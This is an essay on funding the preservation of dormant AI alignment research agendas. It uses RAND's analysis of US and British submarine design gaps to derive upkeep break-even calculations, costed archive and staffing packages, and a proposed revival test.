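- **Improving the Virginia class** would give some specialists real problems, but upgrades rarely change the basic hull or the layout of the machinery.
- **Designing submarines that nobody would build** would let engineers try new hulls and layouts. Germany paid for a new design every six years, and many were never built. But such a study usually employs only 25 to 50 people, who never find out whether their ideas work in construction or at sea.
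- **Designing surface ships** uses many of the same skills, but the existing projects would already be winding down by 2014, and the Navy had at most one new one in prospect.
- **Working with an ally**, probably Britain, would provide real submarine work if the two countries' designs came at different times and they could agree on sharing secrets.

RAND doubted that even a combination of these would preserve skills as well as a new submarine would. It also advised the yards to keep people of different ages. At Electric Boat, about 65 per cent of the engineering support staff were over 50, and a team of only the most experienced people might retire before the next design began.

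### Starting early and working slowly

RAND's preferred solution was to avoid most of the gap. It recommended that the Navy seriously consider starting the next design by 2009 and spreading the work over 20 years, with delivery of the first submarine still planned for about 2029. Peak staffing would fall by about half, and staff could move from the Virginia class to the new design with little idle time.

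Filling the short remaining gap would cost about $50 million at Electric Boat and $15 million at Newport News. The total came to $2.9 billion at either yard, 17 per cent less than the best 15-year plan at Electric Boat and 22 per cent less at Newport News. The saving came mainly from having people work on the new design when they would otherwise have been waiting for it.

The estimate assumed that a slower design would take no more work in total. RAND acknowledged that this might be wrong, because the Navy would have five more years to change its requirements, and some equipment might be obsolete before the first submarine went to sea. Electric Boat's work could grow by about a fifth before the slow plan lost its advantage over the best 15-year plan.

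### The Columbia class

The Columbia class became the replacement for the Ohio class. The Congressional Research Service's *Navy Columbia (SSBN-826) Class Ballistic Missile Submarine Program* (2019) reports that research and development had been under way for several years by December 2019. Its 2024 update reports that the Navy ordered the first boat in fiscal year 2021, a year earlier than in the plan RAND had used. These dates don't show whether the Navy followed RAND's advice on staffing.

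Business Insider reported that Electric Boat and Newport News had designed the submarine together. RAND had estimated that dividing the work would cost at least 9 per cent more than giving it all to Electric Boat, but could preserve a second design team. The first boat was due in October 2027, but a Navy review found that it could be at least 12 to 16 months late because of rising costs, worker shortages and late supplier deliveries. That delay would put delivery between October 2028 and February 2029, close to the date RAND had assumed. Because construction had begun in 2021, the delay is weak evidence about how well the design team had survived the gap.

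### Britain's gap before the Astute class

Britain had already let its design capability shrink. The government gave too little attention to keeping designers between the Vanguard missile submarine programme, which ended in the late 1980s, and the Astute attack submarine programme, which began in 1992. The Ministry of Defence also let its own experts go, mainly because it wanted private industry to take responsibility for design.

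By 2005 the Astute programme was three years late and almost $2 billion over its original budget. The design had taken 84 per cent longer than planned and cost 112 per cent more. The builders had started before enough of the drawings were ready, and at one point had to stop until the designers caught up. Electric Boat provided staff and services to help the shipyard at Barrow finish the drawings, which was possible only because the Americans still had a working design team.

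RAND wrote that the loss of expertise was thought to be an important cause of these problems, though not the only one. But American designers had not been through a gap, and the cost of designing their Seawolf still grew by a larger percentage than the Astute's. Continuous work does not protect a programme from bad planning or an overambitious design.

Schank, Riposo and colleagues (2005), in *The United Kingdom's Nuclear Submarine Industrial Base*, estimated that Britain needed a permanent core of about 200 people. Some specialties needed only a few, while marine engineering and systems engineering each needed about two dozen. The British total is far below the American figures partly because it was the minimum that would preserve the expertise, whereas the American yards would keep enough people to make the next design as cheap as possible. The funder of a dormant research agenda can usually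 afford only the minimum.

### What a research agenda can borrow

The comparison between upkeep and restart costs applies to an agenda of any size. RAND's treatment of training is also useful here, because a large grant can't restart an agenda quickly if only one person is left who can teach it. Abram Demski took four trainees in his 2025 stream on tiling. If he were the only person who could teach the subject, and could take only four newcomers at a time, a funder who wanted a team of 12 would need to plan for several rounds of training.

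Researchers kept on through a gap also need new problems to work on. A researcher who only answers old questions is much like a submarine designer who only repairs existing boats. Writing proposals that nobody will carry out is better, but it is like designing a submarine that nobody will build. A small experiment or proof gives the researcher a chance to be wrong and learn from it, especially if somebody outside the agenda checks the result.

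A funder who knows that money is running out can slow the work down before it stops. Funding for six researcher-years could pay three people for two years or one person for six. The slower plan keeps someone using their research judgement for longer, but a lone researcher has no colleague to argue with and may resign. Work is also more likely to become obsolete in AI than in shipbuilding. A six-year experiment may produce results about models that nobody uses any more, so slowing down suits mathematical agendas better than experimental ones.

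The Navy's scale doesn't apply to an alignment research agenda. Keeping one surplus designer at Electric Boat cost about $200,000 a year, roughly what the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory spent per named researcher, but the Navy was considering keeping hundreds of designers.

The Navy also knew it would probably need another submarine, because the Ohio class would wear out. RAND treated the next design as certain. It estimated that Electric Boat would spend $600 million during the gap to save about $1 billion on the design, so keeping people would save money on average only if the chance of a new design was above about 60 per cent. At Newport News, the break-even chance was about 30 per cent. An alignment agenda with a one-in-five chance of a restart falls below both thresholds, so its upkeep has to cost a much smaller share of what it would save.

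The Navy would pay both to keep the design team through the gap and to build the next submarine, so any savings would be its own. A foundation that supports a researcher for five years may save money only for whoever funds the restart. Funders who might want to revive the agenda could share the cost of that support, but they would have to agree to do so before the team leaves.

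## A credible minimum for an alignment agenda, with a budget and a test

A credible minimum for a dormant agenda is the cheapest upkeep that would let it pass a stated revival test, in which outsiders use the preserved materials to reproduce an old result and take one new step. Most funders can't afford to keep a whole team through a gap, so they need to know this minimum. The funder should write the test before choosing the upkeep, because otherwise it is too easy to decide that whatever the budget allows is enough.

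### When upkeep is worth paying for

Call the yearly upkeep cost u, the number of dormant years T, and the chance that anyone will want the agenda back p. Upkeep is worth paying for if

u × T < p × (restart cost saved + value of time saved)

The value of time saved is what the funder would pay to have the new results sooner, on top of any wages saved.

Suppose upkeep costs $150,000 a year, the agenda lies dormant for three years, and the chance of a restart is one in five. Upkeep then totals $450,000, so it is worth paying for only if it would save more than $2.25 million ($450,000 ÷ 0.2) at the restart. That threshold depends heavily on the assumed chance of a restart.

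| Chance that someone wants the agenda back | Saving needed |
|---|---|
| 5% | $9 million |
| 10% | $4.5 million |
| 20% | $2.25 million |
| 40% | $1.1 million |
| 60% | $750,000 |

A restart team of five people at $200,000 each, about what Vanessa Kosoy's laboratory spent per named researcher, would cost $1 million a year. Spending $2.25 million on upkeep would therefore have to save that team 27 months of work to break even. If the funder would also pay $100,000 for each month sooner that results arrived, saving about 12 months would be enough. A 12-month saving is conceivable for an agenda that takes years to learn, but not for one that a competent group could pick up from its papers in a few months.

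Nobody can estimate p with much confidence, so it may be easier to work out how high p must be for upkeep to be worthwhile. If upkeep would save the five-person team one year, worth $1 million in wages, p has to be above 45 per cent. Opinion about what deserves funding can also change quickly. MIRI closed its agent foundations team in June 2024. In 2026, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) approved $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, to expand what it calls rigorous alignment research, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. The grant may do nothing for agent foundations, but a 2024 forecast of funding for such work could easily have been too low.

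The funder doesn't have to commit to all three years at once. After two years, the first $300,000 has been spent, so the only cost left to consider is the remaining $150,000. If p is still 20 per cent, the final year of upkeep needs to save $750,000. But two years without any interest will often be a reason to lower p.

### Why one person is fragile

Upkeep that relies on a person's judgement fails when that person leaves. Suppose each researcher leaves with probability 0.2 a year, independently of the others, and nobody replaces them. The chance that a particular person is still there after three years is 0.8³, or 51 per cent. With n people, the chance that at least one remains is

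1 − (1 − 0.8³)ⁿ

which is 76 per cent for two people and 88 per cent for three. Over five years the figures fall to 33 per cent for one person, 55 for two and 70 for three.

People paid by the same funder don't leave independently, because they may all lose their salaries on the same day. Suppose that each year there is a 10 per cent chance that the funder stops paying and everyone leaves, and that in other years each person has an 11 per cent chance of leaving for their own reasons. Each person still faces a yearly risk of 20 per cent, but adding people provides much less protection than it would if they left independently.

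| Researchers at the start | Chance that someone remains after three years, if they leave independently | The same chance with one shared funder |
|---|---|---|
| One | 51% | 51% |
| Two | 76% | 66% |
| Three | 88% | 71% |

Hiring more people could not raise the chance above 73 per cent, which is the chance that the money is still coming after three years. With two people in place, finding a second funder would therefore help more than hiring a third person.

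Even well-funded groups can depend on one source. Resolution started with Coefficient Giving as its only funder, though its *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* sets a goal of raising money from a mix of sources later. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists several principal supporters, but Coefficient Giving is one of them, so a change in its policy could affect both organisations.

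The Survival and Flourishing Fund tries to spread the risk with matching pledges, adding to donations that a group raises elsewhere, up to a limit. According to its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, one aim is to make the groups it supports more independent. Such a pledge could help a part-time researcher find a second donor. But the two sources would not be independent, because the matching money would stop if the outside donor stopped giving.

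Upkeep also has to save more if staff might leave. If the whole benefit depends on at least one person still being there, the required saving rises from $2.25 million to about $3 million with two people whose departures are independent, and to $3.4 million if they share a funder. These figures slightly overstate the problem, since the funder stops paying people who leave and might replace them.

### The prices behind three packages

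The packages below use recent grants and stipends where these exist. They allow $60 an hour for an experienced researcher, the rate in Abram Demski's budget, and $5,000 a month for a software maintainer, the rate in the TransformerLens request on Manifund. For a newcomer, MATS offers a stipend of $6,400 a month for its 12-week fellowship in early 2027, or about $17,700 in total, plus housing, meals and travel. Fellows in technical subjects can also spend up to $16,000 a month on computing. For its summer 2026 fellowship, MATS offered a $15,000 stipend and a $12,000 computing budget for the whole 12 weeks.

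Some independent researchers have worked for less. According to Manifund's *Regranting in 2026*, a $25,000 grant in 2023 paid for six months of Joseph Bloom's work, during which he released the SAELens library. Longterm Wiki lists a Long-Term Future Fund grant that gave an independent interpretability researcher a $35,000 stipend and $10,000 for computing.

| | Archive only | Archive, maintained code and problem list | Both, plus two part-time researchers and a yearly trainee |
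|---|---|---|---|
| Making the archive, once | $16,000 | $16,000 | $16,000 |
| Storage and a yearly check | $1,000 a year | $1,000 a year | $1,000 a year |
| Code maintainer, one month a year | None | $5,000 a year | $5,000 a year |
| Problem list, 100 hours a year | None | $6,000 a year | The researchers do this |
| Two researchers, two days a week each | None | None | $88,000 a year |
| One trainee for 12 weeks | None | None | $40,000 a year |
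| Administration and unexpected costs | None | None | $13,000 a year |
| Total for three years | $19,000 | $52,000 | $457,000 |
| Saving needed if p is 20% | $95,000 | $260,000 | About $2.3 million |
| Level it should reach | Read, and run if the experiments are small | Read and run | Read, run and extend |

The archive price covers a month's pay for a departing researcher and another month's pay for a newcomer who tries to use what the researcher saved. The trainee's $40,000 covers the MATS stipend, the $12,000 computing budget and an assumed $10,000 for housing, meals and travel. The storage and administration costs and the amount of work in each row are also assumptions.

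The total depends mostly on the researchers' pay. The staffed package would cost about $212,000 a year at the $100 an hour that Demski thought he could earn elsewhere, or about $95,000 at the rate of Bloom's 2023 grant. A mathematical agenda could do without most of the trainee's computing budget and perhaps the code maintainer.

### What each package should achieve

For $19,000, a newcomer should be able to read the agenda and run at least its smaller experiments. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI*, Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce highly cited AI papers. They at least partly reproduced six of the seven that had shared both code and data, but only five of the 15 that had shared data alone. The sample is small, and papers that share code may be better in other ways, but the result supports saving even untidy code.

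Their results also suggest that a departing researcher should save the exact data files before spending any of the month tidying code. Poorly documented code did little harm as long as people could read it, but problems with data did much more. No attempt succeeded when the online dataset differed from the one described in the paper (five attempts) or when the paper didn't explain how the researchers had split the data for training and testing (four attempts).

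A maintained problem list and code add $33,000 to the cost over three years. At a 20 per cent chance of a restart, they have to save a further $165,000 when the restart happens to break even, which is about two months of the five-person team's time. The problem list could plausibly save that much by keeping the team from working on a question that somebody has already answered. A month of code maintenance a year is harder to justify, since AI agents may be able to make most of the repairs at a restart. If the small test still runs, the money for the maintainer would be better spent on updating the list of failed attempts.

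Neither of these packages keeps anyone exercising their judgement on the agenda. A talented newcomer may still be able to extend it, as Paul Rapoport's trainees did with infra-Bayesianism, but those trainees could learn from people still working on it. The staffed package gives a successor two people to ask and includes a trainee each year, who may replace one of them. Few trainees have stayed on Kosoy's agenda, so a funder shouldn't count on a replacement.

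Keeping two researchers and a trainee costs $405,000 more than the package without them. At a 20 per cent chance of a restart, keeping them has to save another $2 million if the restart happens to break even, so it is probably too expensive for most dormant agendas. It best suits agendas that are more likely to restart, or those where learning to choose the next problem takes years.

### A specification for the revival test

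These judgements about levels are predictions, and a revival test would check them. Here is one design, with numbers that a funder could adjust:

| Part of the test | Rule |
|---|---|
| Participants | Eight people with graduate training in the relevant science who have never worked with the original group |
| Materials | The archive, the published literature, current AI agents and a fixed computing budget |
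| Time limit | Twelve weeks, with about half for the old result |
| Old result | One result that an outsider picks at random from five, after the group has finished the archive |
| New step | Each participant chooses a step, explains in a page why it is worth taking, and carries it out |
| Judging | A former contributor grades anonymous reports, alongside an expert who never worked on the agenda |
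| Adviser arm | Four participants, chosen at random, can also put up to ten hours of written questions to a different former contributor |

Choosing an old result at random stops the group from preparing one experiment well and neglecting the rest. The funder should also decide beforehand how close a participant's number must be to the original. Salunkhe and colleagues' test of AI agents is a good model. For each paper, they chose the cheapest experiment that still supported its main claim, then set the acceptable result and the computing budget before any agent started. Their automatic grader traced the numbers in each agent's final report back to the runs that had produced them. Human participants can also copy the published number, so the judges should ask for logs.

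The judges should record how far each participant got, and when, because a pass or fail result would hide partial progress. The strongest agent in that study made substantial progress on 67 per cent of the papers without released weights, but fully reproduced only 27 per cent. A participant who has the code running and the right pattern of results may be a week from finishing.

### Precedents for the time limit and the participants

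Experience with reproducing papers suggests that a few days would be too short. Gundersen and colleagues allowed 40 hours for each paper and ran out of time on 12 of the 22 they attempted. They completed every experiment for only three papers. Raff's longest successful attempt took four and a half years of intermittent work (*A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research*, 2019). *Research Reproducibility as a Survival Analysis* (2020) argues for recording how long each attempt takes, because a failed attempt may succeed if somebody continues. These records would also help with the break-even rule, which needs an estimate of the time the archive saves. To make that estimate, the funder would have to add a few participants who have only the published papers, since everyone else in the test has the archive.

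Reproducibility challenges show that people will volunteer for such work. The ML Reproducibility Challenge, which began in 2018, was aimed largely at students doing coursework, according to its *Announcing MLRC 2023*. It is now an official track at NeurIPS, according to the conference's *Call for Reproducibility Papers*, so participants in a revival test might get a publication out of the first half. ReScience's *Ten Years Reproducibility Challenge* invited scientists to rerun code from their own papers published before 2010. This is a good test of software rot but a poor test of documents, because scientists may remember details they never wrote down.

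The closest precedent for isolating people with documents is an exercise at the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory in the 1960s, described by the National Security Archive (2025). The laboratory wanted to know whether a country without access to secrets could design a nuclear weapon, so it gave the task to a few young physicists who had only unclassified literature. They could communicate with their oversight committee only in writing, because managers feared that "raised eyebrows or surprised expressions" would give hints. The laboratory had planned for one year, but the work took about three. After the physicists' final briefing, an experienced weapons designer told them their design would have worked.

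The revival test copies this exercise's use of written questions and an expert verdict. However, when asked whether any three physicists could have succeeded at Livermore, the same designer suggested not, because these three were in the top quarter of American physics PhDs. A funder who tests an archive on exceptional people will therefore learn little about how an ordinary research team would manage.

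Two reviewers of the exercise also said that the physicists had chosen the more scientifically appealing of two designs, although the other would have been quicker. Participants in a revival test may likewise choose an elegant new step over a useful one, so they should explain their choice before starting.

### What the adviser arm can show

Raff's attempts to reproduce papers are the best reason to include an adviser. He sent questions about 50 papers to their authors, and reproduced 22 of the 26 papers whose authors replied and one of the 24 whose authors didn't. He reproduced about two thirds of the papers whose authors he never contacted, so he had probably asked mainly about the difficult ones.

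The difference may not be entirely due to the advice. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2020) notes that large replication studies in other fields found no similar benefit from involving the authors, and that authors who knew their results would hold up may have been more willing to help. Assigning advisers at random would remove this problem, because access to help would no longer depend on who chose to answer.

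Eight participants would still be too few for a precise comparison. If all four people with an adviser passed and only one of the others did, a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in seven. The written questions may be more informative than the scores, because they show what to add to the archive.

If most participants pass with the archive alone, the funder has little reason to pay for part-time researchers. If people pass only with an adviser, the funder could first agree to pay a former contributor for a few weeks' help when the work restarts, which would be far cheaper than funding two part-time posts for years. If almost nobody passes in either group, the agenda can't be revived within the test's time and budget, and the funder should either improve the materials while the original researchers are available or stop describing the agenda as preserved.

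The full test would cost about $142,000 in stipends at the MATS rate, plus up to $96,000 for computing. That is too much to spend on checking a $19,000 archive. For the archive alone, the price already includes a month of a newcomer's time, which can serve as a small test of whether the newcomer can read and run what it contains. In the staffed package, each year's trainee could work from the archive alone for the first six weeks and with the researchers for the other six. This would test the archive every year at almost no extra cost, though the trainee would have less time to learn from the researchers. The full test makes more sense for a large funder that wants to compare preservation methods across several agendas.

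### The case for spending the money on active work

Critics of paying for dormant agendas can point to the results of small grants to active research. In August 2023 Manifund's donors gave $143,000, slightly less than the staffed package costs for one year, to help start Timaeus, a research organisation that later merged into Resolution. Manifund calculates that this stake had grown 53-fold to $7.6 million, judged by the money raised since. Two grants to Lyptus Research in April 2026, listed by Manifund as bridge funding, came to $150,000. Such grants may keep an existing team together and avoid the need for a revival.

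The Timaeus figure is a poor estimate of what the next grant would achieve. Manifund gave it as an example of its successes, and it measures later funders' enthusiasm rather than progress on alignment. Manifund also writes that people expect a great deal of new money from Anthropic and OpenAI, but that good opportunities to spend it are scarce. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* records that the donor adviser Longview directed over $60 million in 2025, more than twice its 2024 figure. If good projects are scarcer than money, spending $19,000 on an archive takes little away from other work.

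Experienced people are scarcer than money, which makes the objection much stronger against the staffed package. Two researchers who each give two days a week to a dormant agenda could spend that time on an active one, where their work may be worth far more than a salary of $60 an hour. If a funder values that work at $150 an hour, the researchers' time alone costs about $220,000 a year. With a 20 per cent chance of a restart, the package would have to save $3.3 million when the agenda restarts to cover three years of their time. The archive takes one researcher only a month, so the objection hardly applies to it.

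### False assurance

A token programme could also be worse than nothing. If a funder announces that an agenda has been preserved, other people have less reason to save the files, interview the researchers or offer them jobs. The danger is greatest just after a team closes, when these things are still easy. Five years later, a successor may find only a web page, a broken link and one former researcher who hasn't thought about the subject since. The National Nuclear Security Administration had a similar problem with Fogbank when it dropped the substitute because it was confident it could make the material again.

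Suppose a proper archive would cost $19,000 and the agenda's original team would have made one anyway. A funder then offers $5,000 for a "preservation programme", and the team, thinking someone else is now responsible, saves only its papers. Even if everyone involved is sincere, the programme has replaced an archive that might have been enough to revive the agenda with a set of papers that probably isn't.

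A funder can reduce this risk by publishing exactly what the latest test found. A successor learns far more from "Two outsiders ran the main experiment in March 2027, but neither found a worthwhile new step" than from "preserved". The statement should have an expiry date, perhaps two years later, because software and models change and people forget. If nobody repeats the test by then, the funder should withdraw the statement.

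Passing the test can give false assurance. Even if all three participants pass, the true pass rate for similar people could still be below 40 per cent. The participants may also have been unusually able, or the new step may have been easy for the AI agents of that year. A funder should be cautious about a pass but can act on most failures straight away. For example, if a participant can't open the data in the first week, the person who saved it may still have another copy.
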